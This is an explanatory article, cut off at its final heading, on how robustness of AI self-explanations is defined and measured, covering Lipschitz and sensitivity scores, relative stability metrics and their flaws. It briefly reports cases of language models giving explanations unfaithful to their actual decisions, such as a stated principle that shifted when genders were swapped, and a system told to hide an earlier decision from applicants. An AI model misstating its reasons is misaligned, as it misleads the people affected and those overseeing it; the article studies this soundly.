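# Robustness of self-explanations: how sensitivity and stability are defined, why they are rarely measured, and how to test them

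## What is a self-explanation, and what would make it robust?

A self-explanation is a system's own account of its output or behaviour. For example, software that refuses a loan may also give the applicant written reasons, and a driverless ferry may announce why it has slowed down. Explanation robustness is how well an explanation withstands changes that should not affect it. It is a topic in explainable AI, which is research on making the decisions of automated systems understandable to people.

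Suppose a lender's system refuses an application and gives the applicant's income as the reason. The applicant adds a missing space to the postcode, changes nothing else, and applies again. The system refuses again, but this time it gives the applicant's age as the reason.

The case is invented but plausible. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a research system in which a language model decides on loan applications and writes to the applicants. If it refuses a loan, the letter lists the main reasons in plain language and the steps to take before reapplying. When the model reconsiders a decision it got wrong, its instructions require a message that reads like a first decision, with no hint of the earlier one. Most applicants would see only one letter, so they could not notice that the reason had changed.

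The difference matters to someone who wants to contest the refusal. An applicant who believes the first letter will try to earn more or borrow less. One who believes the second can do nothing about the stated reason, but may have a legal complaint. In the United States, under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if it does not count old age against anyone. A creditor who relies on judgement instead may not refuse an applicant because of age, and may use age only to interpret other facts, such as a short employment record.

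European law also depends on getting the reason right. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a ruling on a case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A newer EU directive on consumer credit entitles borrowers to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data (quoted from Lawplayer). Member states have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

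An engineer debugging the system needs the reason in order to know where to look, because the income field and the age field may have different faults behind them. Someone who oversees the system wants to know how it will treat the next applicant. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests that last use. It covers 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of slightly different questions. Other models predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of its first answer. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, but 5–15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, saying that its principle was not to take active measures, but it swerved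 when the men and women were exchanged.

Loan applicants also extrapolate from explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, whom a lender advises to raise her balance to $14,000. She may well assume that people of roughly her age and income would get the same advice. She would be right if the lender's model had a simple boundary between approval and refusal. But Günther and colleagues show that with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, a slight change in the starting point can make the same advice fail. She cannot tell from the advice which type of model the lender uses.

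### Why neither letter need be false

It looks as though one of the two loan letters must be wrong. The case does not establish that, still less which one.

The letters' faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect what produced the output, is in doubt. Their plausibility, or how convincing they seem to a person, doesn't help settle the question, because low income and the wrong age are both reasons one expects from a lender. A model can supply such reasons from its general associations without using the file. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) traces a failure of this sort in a small language model used to put the evidence behind a credit-risk score into words. When that evidence contradicted the model's prior belief that high income is good or that young borrowers are risky, its explanation followed the prior belief instead of the evidence.

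Two different reasons can nonetheless both be faithful, most plainly when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home fit to live in. Either fact bars admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by the assets, which was true. But a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V modelled seven rule systems, covering benefits and computer access control. In six of them, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing any single correct reason. The language models in that work were explaining the decisions of a rule system, not their own, but the same logic applies to self-explanations.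 If low income and age are each enough to reject the application, both letters are true but incomplete.

Credit scoring is a subtler case, because many factors each contribute a little and the creditor has to pick which to mention. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, but it does not prescribe one way to choose among them. A creditor may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can rank different factors first for the same person and the same score.

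Alternatively, the reasons may really have changed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models can react to spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, so removing a comma may alter the answer. If formatting can change a decision, it can presumably also change the model's reasons for reaching the same decision. Each letter would then be faithful to its own run, and the fault would lie in how the model decides. Or both letters could be false because the model based the refusal on the postcode itself, which neither mentions.

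Telling these possibilities apart requires an experiment. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, made to see what else changes. Adding the extra space to the postcode is one example. Raising the income on the form while holding everything else fixed is another, and it is more informative for checking the first letter. But no experiment measures faithfulness directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

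### Explanations from outside and from inside

Most research on explanation robustness has focused on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME perturbs the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original one near that input. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for the output among the parts of the input. Both produce a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For the loan, it might give income a large negative score, age a smaller one, and the postcode a score close to zero.

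A self-explanation comes from the same system that made the decision. A language model is still explaining itself even if it gives its reasons after its answer, whereas a second language model that narrates a bank's credit score is a post-hoc explainer. When a post-hoc explanation is unstable, the outside method may be at fault. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that such methods can produce explanations that change faster than the model they describe. A self-explanation involves no outside method, so its instability is a property of the system itself. The three kinds of system called self-explaining differ greatly in how closely the explanation is tied to the decision.

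Explanation and prediction are tied most closely in neural networks that compute the prediction from the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) designed the best-known example in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. One part of their network turns the input into a small set of concepts, a second gives each concept a relevance score for that input, and a third combines concepts and scores into the prediction. The explanation is the list of concepts with their scores. When the network classified handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, and it counted strongly towards a 7. The scores shown to the reader are always the ones used for the prediction, but they can still differ greatly between two nearly identical inputs, because a flexible neural network computes them afresh for each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola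 therefore required similar inputs to yield similar explanations, and added a penalty during training to encourage this. They also tried to help readers work out what each learned concept means by displaying the training examples that activate it most.

Language models that state their reasons in words have no such tie built in. Whether a model writes out its reasoning before answering or justifies its answer afterwards, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this amounts to introspection, since the model has no separate record of how it reached its prediction. They add that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. However, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This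 is evidence against the view that self-explanations are only plausible stories any capable writer could have supplied, but they could still be wrong or unstable much of the time.

The remaining kind of self-explanation comes from engineering, where adaptive systems such as vehicles, ferries and smart homes adjust their own behaviour as conditions change, and some are designed to detect when that behaviour needs explaining. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime, which may mean during the event, shortly after it, or in a later investigation. Its review of the field found that work on robustness had not begun. In MAB-EX, one framework it describes, the system runs a loop in which it monitors itself through sensors or logs, checks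 the results for behaviour that needs explaining, builds an explanation from an internal model of causes, and presents it to the user. Much of this work exists only as a concept or a prototype. In one prototype, a neural network on a model car detects anomalies and matches them to a list of known causes.

Systems like these can fail in a way a loan letter cannot, because a slight change in a sensor reading might determine whether the ferry gives any explanation at all, even if its course stays the same. Beyer and colleagues also set a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation. It has to connect the important features and at least one reason to the behaviour that followed, so a ranking of features alone does not qualify. However, they allow an external module to produce the explanation if it works as part of the larger system, so the line between post-hoc and self-explanation is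 less sharp in engineering than it is for a language model.

### What a robustness test looks for

In all three kinds of system, the input, the output and the explanation can each vary. Much confusion comes from tracking only one or two of them. The table lists the most useful combinations for the loan example. A change is "trivial" if it should have no bearing on the decision, such as different spacing in a postcode, and "relevant" if it should.

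| Input | Output | Explanation | In the loan case | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | Different | The same form goes in twice; refusal for income, then for age | Repeat variation: explanations of the very same input differ between runs |
| Trivial change | Same | Same | New postcode spacing; refusal for income both times | A robust explanation |
| Trivial change | Same | Different | New postcode spacing; refusal for income, then for age | **The failure a robustness test looks for** |
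| Trivial change | Different | Different | New postcode spacing turns refusal into approval, with new reasons | An unstable decision; the explanation may be right to change |
| Relevant change | Same | Different | Higher income; still a refusal, now for age | Possibly correct, if income no longer stands in the way |
| Relevant change | Different | Same | Higher income brings approval, but both letters mention only length of employment | An explanation that misses what made the difference |

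A robustness test makes a trivial change to the input, confirms that the output has stayed the same, and checks whether the explanation has too. Formal measures quantify how much the explanation changed. Subhash and colleagues argue that consistent explanations matter in practice because people assume an explanation for one input also applies to others they perceive as similar, and may act wrongly if it does not. They also found that papers use different terms for the same property, which one may call robustness and another stability or even fidelity.

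*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gives a real example of this failure in language models' reports about their own state, such as "I'm uncertain". Rewording the situation changed the reports, although the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same. In other cases the explanation should change, as in an example from Mayne and colleagues. A language model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age, and it gives a different answer for each. Age must have mattered, so a faithful explanation should mention it, and the two explanations should differ.

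The loan case also lacks a control. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that language models can give different answers, and different reasons, to an identical prompt on separate runs. If the applicant had resubmitted the original form without adding the missing space to the postcode, the reason might still have switched from income to age.

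## How are sensitivity and stability defined, and do the scores work?

Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation with low sensitivity is robust. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations when the model treats those inputs alike. Researchers have turned these ideas into several scores, but the scores can disagree about where an explanation is least robust, and a good score is weaker evidence than it seems.

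Almost all the scores apply to feature attributions, because lists of numbers are easy to compare. In the loan case, the explanation might be (0.6, 0.3), where 0.6 is the influence of income and 0.3 the influence of age. Some published formulas use $f$ for the explanation and others use it for the model. In the formulas below, $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, and $f$ is the model. $\|a-b\|$ is the size of the difference between $a$ and $b$. This is normally the straight-line distance, which is found by subtracting the numbers pair by pair, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

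### How fast an explanation changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the score that most later ones modify. They started from an idea in calculus called Lipschitz continuity. A function has this property if its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input. Applied to all possible inputs at once, the requirement would be too strict, since nobody expects two very different loan applicants to get similar explanations. So they used a local version, which looks only at the neighbourhood of one input:

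$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|E(x_i) - E(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of interest and $x_j$ is a neighbour. The ball $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every possible input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. The top of the fraction is the change in the explanation, the bottom is the change in the input, and the subscript 2 marks straight-line distance. The score $\hat{L}(x_i)$, known as the local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest ratio found anywhere in the ball. (The original formula has "argmax", which would return the neighbour instead of the ratio, but the published results are ratios.)

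Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for that maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next neighbour to try. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and allowed 200 tries per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. In one test, the search altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The image classifier classified both versions correctly as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the maps of which pixels mattered were very different.

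Some inputs do not allow small steps. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, consists of categories, and nobody can belong to a category by 0.1 more. For such cases they defined a version that uses only real examples:

$$\tilde{L}_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|E(x_i) - E(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}, \qquad \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x_i) = \{x_j \in X : \|x_i - x_j\| \le \epsilon\}$$

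$X$ is a finite sample, such as the roughly 600 people in the COMPAS test set, and $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x_i)$ is the set of those within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. This needs no search, but it can reveal a problem only if the sample happens to contain two suitably similar people, and someone with no near neighbours gets no score.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that neither score has an ideal value, and they use both only to compare explanation methods. Even these comparisons require care with units. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the number representing the same pay rise is a thousand times smaller, and the ratio is a thousand times larger.

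The formula is also broader than the idea behind it. The idea concerns changes too subtle to affect the prediction much, but the formula allows neighbours for which the model predicts a different class. When Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) restated the score in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, they required the two inputs to receive the same predicted class.

### How far an explanation changes

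Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division by distance. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a given radius:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|E(y) - E(x)\|$$

The radius is $r$, and $y$ is any input within that radius of $x$.

They had a practical reason. Many neural networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A ReLU's slope jumps where its input crosses zero, so an explanation built from slopes (gradients) jumps there too. As two inputs on either side of the jump move closer together, the change in the explanation stays the same while the distance between them shrinks towards zero, so the Lipschitz ratio grows without limit. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the explanation's scores do.

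When the Lipschitz ratio is finite, max-sensitivity cannot exceed the ratio times $r$. But low max-sensitivity does not limit the ratio, which may still be very large.

Later researchers also use an average, which they credit to Yeh and colleagues. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, write it, in slightly different notation, as:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \|E(y) - E(x)\|$$

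$S$ is a random sample of inputs within the radius, and $|S|$ is its size. A system that gives everybody the same explanation gets zero, the best possible value, on all of these scores.

### A worked example

Suppose the explanation at $x$ is (0.6, 0.3), and that we know the explanations for two neighbours, one ten times closer than the other.

| | Far neighbour | Near neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from $x$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
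| Explanation | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.57, 0.34) |
| Change in explanation | 0.141 | 0.05 |
| Change divided by distance | 1.41 | 5 |

Both numbers change by 0.1 for the far neighbour, which gives $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.141$. They change by 0.03 and 0.04 for the near one, which gives 0.05. With a radius of 0.1 and only these two neighbours, max-sensitivity is 0.141 and comes from the far neighbour, while the local Lipschitz estimate is 5 and comes from the near one. The average sensitivity is 0.096. An engineer looking for the worst case would therefore inspect a different neighbour depending on whether they used max-sensitivity or the Lipschitz estimate. If the radius shrinks to 0.05, max-sensitivity drops to 0.05 while the Lipschitz estimate stays at 5, so a max-sensitivity score is hard to interpret without its radius.

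Max-sensitivity measures how different the explanations of two similar applicants could be. The ratio is better for finding sudden jumps, but variation between repeat runs easily inflates it. If two runs on an identical form typically differ by 0.05, the near neighbour's whole change of 0.05 could be noise, and at a distance of 0.001 the same noise would produce a ratio of 50. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP are prone to this because they rely on random sampling. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found such methods less robust than gradient-based ones, and repeat variation may explain part of that gap.

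Neither score measures whether the main reason changes. Income outweighs age for both neighbours, so a refusal letter that gives only the main reason would stay the same. If the scores for income and age had instead moved from (0.46, 0.44) to (0.44, 0.46), the change would have been 0.028, smaller than either change in the table. But the main reason would have switched from income to age, which is the change an applicant would notice.

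### Allowing for changes inside the model

Agarwal and colleagues object that the Lipschitz score treats the model as a black box and assumes that it behaves similarly on similar inputs. They trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points, then moved some of the points slightly. The network classified every moved point as before, but its internal representations of some had shifted far from the originals and now resembled those of the other class. They think the explanation should change when the network reaches the same answer in a different way.

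They therefore proposed three scores that compare the change in the explanation with a change in something else. All three have the same numerator, the relative change in the explanation:

$$\Delta_E = \left\| \frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|_p$$

The division is feature by feature, so a score that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 has changed by half. The subscript $p$ sets the type of distance, and $p = 2$ is the straight-line kind. The three scores are relative input stability (RIS), relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS):

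$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_E}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_E}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{\mathcal{L}_x - \mathcal{L}_{x'}}{\mathcal{L}_x}\right\|_p, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_E}{\max\left(\|h(x) - h(x')\|_p, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

In all three measures, $x'$ ranges over neighbours of $x$ that receive the same predicted class. $\mathcal{L}_x$ is the model's internal representation of $x$, such as the activity of a hidden layer. $h(x)$ is the logits, the raw scores from which the model derives its class. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. ROS is meant for testers who can see the model's outputs but not its internals. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so a higher score is worse.

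In the worked example, the relative change in the explanation is 0.373 for the far neighbour and 0.142 for the near one. Suppose the relative change in the hidden layer is 0.02 for the far neighbour and 0.10 for the near one. Dividing the explanation changes by the hidden-layer changes gives representation ratios of 18.6 and 1.4, so the far neighbour becomes the worst case. The near neighbour had the worse Lipschitz ratio, but it now looks acceptable because the model changed more.

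That is sensible for an engineer who wants explanations to track the model, but less reassuring for an applicant who made a trivial correction and got a new reason, because RRS can be low in that case.

Because the numerator is relative, features that hardly matter can dominate the score. No reader would care if the postcode's influence went from 0.001 to 0.011, but that is a relative change of 10, while income falling from 0.6 to 0.3 adds only 0.5. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ does not help because it protects only the score's denominator.

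Agarwal and colleagues compared explanation methods on three datasets about credit, bail and income. They drew 100 test cases from each, made 50 perturbed copies of every case, and included randomly assigned importance scores as a control. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, outperformed the others on RRS and ROS by 12.7% on average. Median RIS was lower than median RRS and ROS for all methods because the metrics have different denominators, so the lower values don't indicate greater stability.

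They also proved that, for neural networks, RIS is at most RRS times a constant that depends on how sharply the network's first layers respond to the input. The limit held in their tests, but it was on average 233% above the measured RIS. It can therefore serve as a consistency check, but it is not much use for estimating one score from the other.

### The same words for different measurements

Anyone comparing published results has to check what was measured, because "sensitivity" and "stability" each have several meanings. The sharpest clash comes from Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, who study models that classify text. Their "sensitivity" is the smallest amount of noise, applied only to the words an explanation cites as important, that changes the model's prediction:

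$$\epsilon_{r_k} = \min \|\delta_{r_k}\|_F \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta_{r_k}) \neq y$$

The cited words are $r_k$, and $y$ is the original prediction. The model represents each word of the text $x$ as a list of numbers called an embedding, and $e(x)$ is the table of these embeddings. The noise $\delta_{r_k}$ is zero everywhere except at the cited words. Its size is measured by $\|\cdot\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a table. Yin and colleagues approximate the minimum with an adversarial attack, a search for the most damaging small change, and combine the results for different numbers of cited words.

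A low value is good here too, but for a different reason. If very little noise on the cited words overturns the prediction, the model was relying on them. The score therefore measures faithfulness, not whether the explanation would change, because no second explanation is computed.

What Yin and colleagues call stability is much closer to the usual meaning. They replace some words with synonyms and look for the replacement that most disturbs the explanation's ranking of words by importance:

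$$\arg\max_{\tilde{x}} D(m(x), m(\tilde{x})) \quad \text{such that} \quad |s_y(e(x)) - s_y(e(\tilde{x}))| \le \tau, \;\; \|x - \tilde{x}\|_0 \le k$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the reworded text, $m$ is the importance ranking, $D$ is the difference between two rankings, and $s_y$ is the model's score for its original prediction. This score may change by at most $\tau$, and at most $k$ words may differ. The limit on $s_y$ is stricter than requiring the same class, since it also excludes rewordings that leave the model much less certain. The final score is Spearman's rank correlation, so higher is better. It is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

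They applied both criteria to BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative. They also measured comprehensiveness, the loss in the model's performance when the tester deletes the cited words. These are six of the methods they compared:

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | "Sensitivity" of Yin and colleagues (lower is better) | Their "stability" (higher is better) |
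|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.562** | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | **0.542** | **0.853** |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

LIME scores clearly best when the test deletes words, but poorly when it swaps synonyms. On a second set of reviews, from Yelp, it again had the best comprehensiveness, but its stability was 0.002, meaning that after the worst swap the search could find, its ranking of the words was almost unrelated to the original ranking.

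Yin and colleagues themselves designed VaPGD, which scores best on the other two criteria. It uses the same kind of adversarial attack as their sensitivity score, which gives it some advantage, and it beats the plain gradient by only 0.004 and 0.003. The contrast with LIME is more informative. Yin and colleagues concede that a low stability score may come from either the model or the explanation method, and that their test does not separate the two.

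"Sensitivity" has another meaning in the theory of feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it as an axiom, which requires that any feature that changes the prediction receive a nonzero score. An explanation method can satisfy this axiom and still be highly sensitive in the ordinary sense.

"Stability" can also refer to repeat variation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explanation method many times on one unchanged input, so that each feature gets a spread of scores. They then measure how far the spreads of two features, $p$ and $q$, overlap:

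$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(t), q(t))\,dt}{\int \max(p(t), q(t))\,dt}$$

Here $t$ is a possible score, and $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the densities of the two features' scores at $t$. The result is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if its top $k$ features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold, so their order can be trusted. SHAP and LIME were compared on a random forest, with 50 runs on each of 50 inputs per dataset. SHAP's order held at least as far down the list as LIME's for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two.

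SHAP did so well partly because, with enough samples, it gave almost identical scores every time. A method with no randomness would give the same scores on every run, but a trivial change to the input might still overturn its explanation, so consistency across runs and robustness to input changes need separate tests.

### Can the scores detect random explanations?

A sensitivity score should at least distinguish a robust explanation from a meaningless one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity in two situations where they believed they knew the right answer.

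The case meant to be perfectly robust was a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. It was trained on 50,000 artificial images of squares, crosses and circles over textured backgrounds. Each test in the tree examines one pixel, so it was possible to trace the path for any image and calculate how much each pixel contributed. Both scores were 0.000, as expected.

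Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested the opposite case, replacing the explanation with random noise from a normal distribution and the model's prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. They expected both scores to be 1.0, meaning a complete lack of robustness, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. By these scores, pure noise was almost as robust as the decision tree's exact explanation. The researchers concluded that both scores are unreliable.

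This alarming finding does not fit the formulas. Two independent draws from the bell curve they used differ by about 1.1 on average. The straight-line distance between two 100-pixel explanations drawn this way is about 14, and it grows with the number of pixels. Max-sensitivity as defined should therefore have been far above 1, and it has no upper limit that would make 1.0 the natural score for total failure. Something in the calculation must have shrunk the result, perhaps a rescaling step or the reuse of the same noise for neighbouring images.

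Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the scores hide the lack of robustness by considering only neighbours whose prediction differs from the original by less than a threshold. But the formulas they give restrict the distance between inputs and contain no condition on the predictions.

The decision-tree result is also only limited evidence that the scores work, because a score that was always close to zero would have passed. Even an exact explanation of a tree may not be robust, since a small change that pushes one pixel across a threshold changes the path through the tree, and the correct explanation with it. The scores of zero suggest that the perturbations never changed the path.

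The experiment is best read as a warning about how these scores were computed, since it does not show that the definitions cannot detect noise. Random controls have behaved as expected elsewhere. In the SST-2 results, for example, random importance scores had by far the worst stability, at −0.343. The value is negative because the search picks the synonym swap that disturbs the ranking most. Anyone who uses a sensitivity score can run the same control on their own software, and should distrust the score if noise does well.

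### Why sampling makes explanations look more robust

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation across infinitely many neighbouring inputs, and software can try only some of them. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by drawing neighbours at random (Monte Carlo sampling) and keeping the largest change. If the explanation method always gives the same explanation for the same input, this estimate cannot exceed the true maximum, so any error makes the explanation look more robust than it is.

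Random sampling can easily miss a small region where an explanation goes badly wrong. If that region makes up 1% of the neighbourhood, 10 random samples will all miss it 90% of the time, 50 samples 61% of the time, and 200 samples 13% of the time. The problem is worse for the Lipschitz ratio when inputs have many features. In a 100-dimensional ball, fewer than one point in $10^{30}$ lies within half the radius of the centre, so random sampling will practically never try a neighbour as close as the one in the worked example.

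A directed search, like that of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, should come closer to the maximum for the same number of tries, though it too can only underestimate it. They allowed LIME and SHAP fewer tries than the other methods, which if anything made those two look more robust. LIME and SHAP still came out as less robust, so the difference in tries doesn't explain that result.

A sample average has no such bias, because its errors cancel out over repeated samples. But it can hide a serious failure. If one neighbour in a hundred has a change of 1 and the rest have none, the true average sensitivity is only 0.01, and ten random samples will average 0 about 90% of the time.

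A high max-sensitivity score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, because it comes with a specific neighbour whose explanation is very different, and anyone can check it. A low score may only mean that the search was too short to find such a neighbour.

Sampling can support a weaker claim. If none of 300 random neighbours shows a serious change, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the neighbourhood would. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with "soft stability". The paper uses "stability" in yet another sense, to mean that the prediction should hold when someone adds further features to the ones the explanation selected. Sampling can provide the paper's guarantee because it is a probability, but could not provide a worst-case guarantee.

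### How researchers use the scores in 2026

Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity remain the standard measures of robustness. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) evaluated 13 explanation methods for models that read documents such as forms and receipts, and these were the only two of its 17 metrics that measured robustness. Despite their names, Sensitivity-N measures faithfulness, and Non-Sensitivity checks whether features with a score of zero have no effect.

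They estimated both robustness scores from ten random perturbations per input, within a radius of 0.02. By the arithmetic above, ten samples would usually miss a failure that affects 1% of the neighbourhood. The two scores ranked the explanation methods in much the same order, but this is weak confirmation, since the scores differ only in whether they take the largest or the average of the same kind of change. Saifullah and colleagues formally checked whether their metrics agreed with one another and rejected two as unreliable, but the check covered only faithfulness and complexity, not robustness.

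Their results also show that a good score is easy to misread. The most robust method was attention rollout, which traces how much weight the model's layers give to each part of the input. It also scored among the worst on complexity, which generally means that an explanation spreads importance over many features instead of a few. Explanations that give every feature nearly the same importance can't differ much from each other, so some of attention rollout's robustness may come from how little its explanations distinguish between features.

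Comparing such figures across publications is harder still, because software packages compute scores of the same name differently. Saifullah and colleagues adapted their max-sensitivity code from Captum, a library of explanation tools that by default draws neighbours from a box-shaped region around the input. Quantus, another toolkit, takes 200 samples by default and lets the user choose how to scale the result. According to Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*, its robustness scores can also leave out cases where the perturbation changed the prediction, but this option is off by default.

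The code of a third package, attribench, includes a step that divides each explanation by its largest score. In the worked example, (0.6, 0.3) would become (1, 0.5) and the far neighbour's (0.5, 0.4) would become (1, 0.8). Max-sensitivity would then be 0.3 instead of 0.141 for the same model, inputs and explanations.

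## When should an explanation change, and when should it stay the same?

Yeh and colleagues note a flaw in their own measure, max-sensitivity. A constant explanation gets the lowest and therefore best possible score, even if its content is nonsense. For example, a lender could get this score by telling every refused applicant that their income is too low. Applicants would learn nothing about their own cases, and the explanation would be false for those with high incomes.

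They also object that a faithful explanation may have to be erratic if the model is. Suppose a model rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000. Income is a reason to reject an applicant who earns $29,999 but not one who earns $30,001, so the explanation ought to change between them. Subhash and colleagues warn that a cap on the Lipschitz ratio discourages every large change in the explanation over a small distance, even when the prediction changes too. They recommend making explanations as robust as possible subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

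Stability is therefore desirable only when the model's reasons for its output stay the same. When those reasons change, the explanation should change too, a property called responsiveness.

### Erratic models and erratic explanations

Subhash and colleagues distinguish explanation sensitivity from model sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the input changes the model's output. Either can be high while the other is low.

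| Model sensitivity | Explanation sensitivity | In the loan case | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Similar applicants all get refusals that cite income | A robust explanation, or the same letter for everybody |
| Low | High | Similar applicants all get refusals, but the reason jumps between income and age | A poor explanation, or a model that reaches the same refusal in different ways |
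| High | High | Trivial changes flip both the decision and the reasons | An erratic model, which the explanation may describe faithfully |
| High | Low | Trivial changes flip the decision, but every refusal cites income | An explanation that hides the model's instability, or one that describes its average behaviour |

A sensitivity score measures only the explanation, so a lender with sound, consistent reasons gets the same good score as one whose decisions flip at random while its explanation letter stays the same. Also measuring the model's output distinguishes these two lenders, but it does not show what has gone wrong when the output is steady and the explanation changes.

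Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since a model choosing at random between two classes would still repeat its answer half the time. To test this, they needed a model whose reasoning they could observe without an outside explanation method. They built a text classifier in two parts. The first part selected about 20% of the words in a film review, and the second classified the review from those words alone. If the selected words changed, the classifier was using different information.

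They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. By changing 10% of the words, they found a variant whose selection shared no words with the original selection for 31.8% of the reviews, even counting synonyms as the same word. Changing 20% raised this to 50.5%.

These figures come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so ordinary rewording would presumably have this effect less often. The reviews in this dataset are also single sentences, so a fifth of the words is only a handful, and the whole selection can change more easily. Still, the result undermines any test that treats an explanation as faulty whenever it changes and the label does not. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanations on models that resist such attacks and excluding low-confidence predictions.

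### Can smoothing make an explanation both steadier and more faithful?

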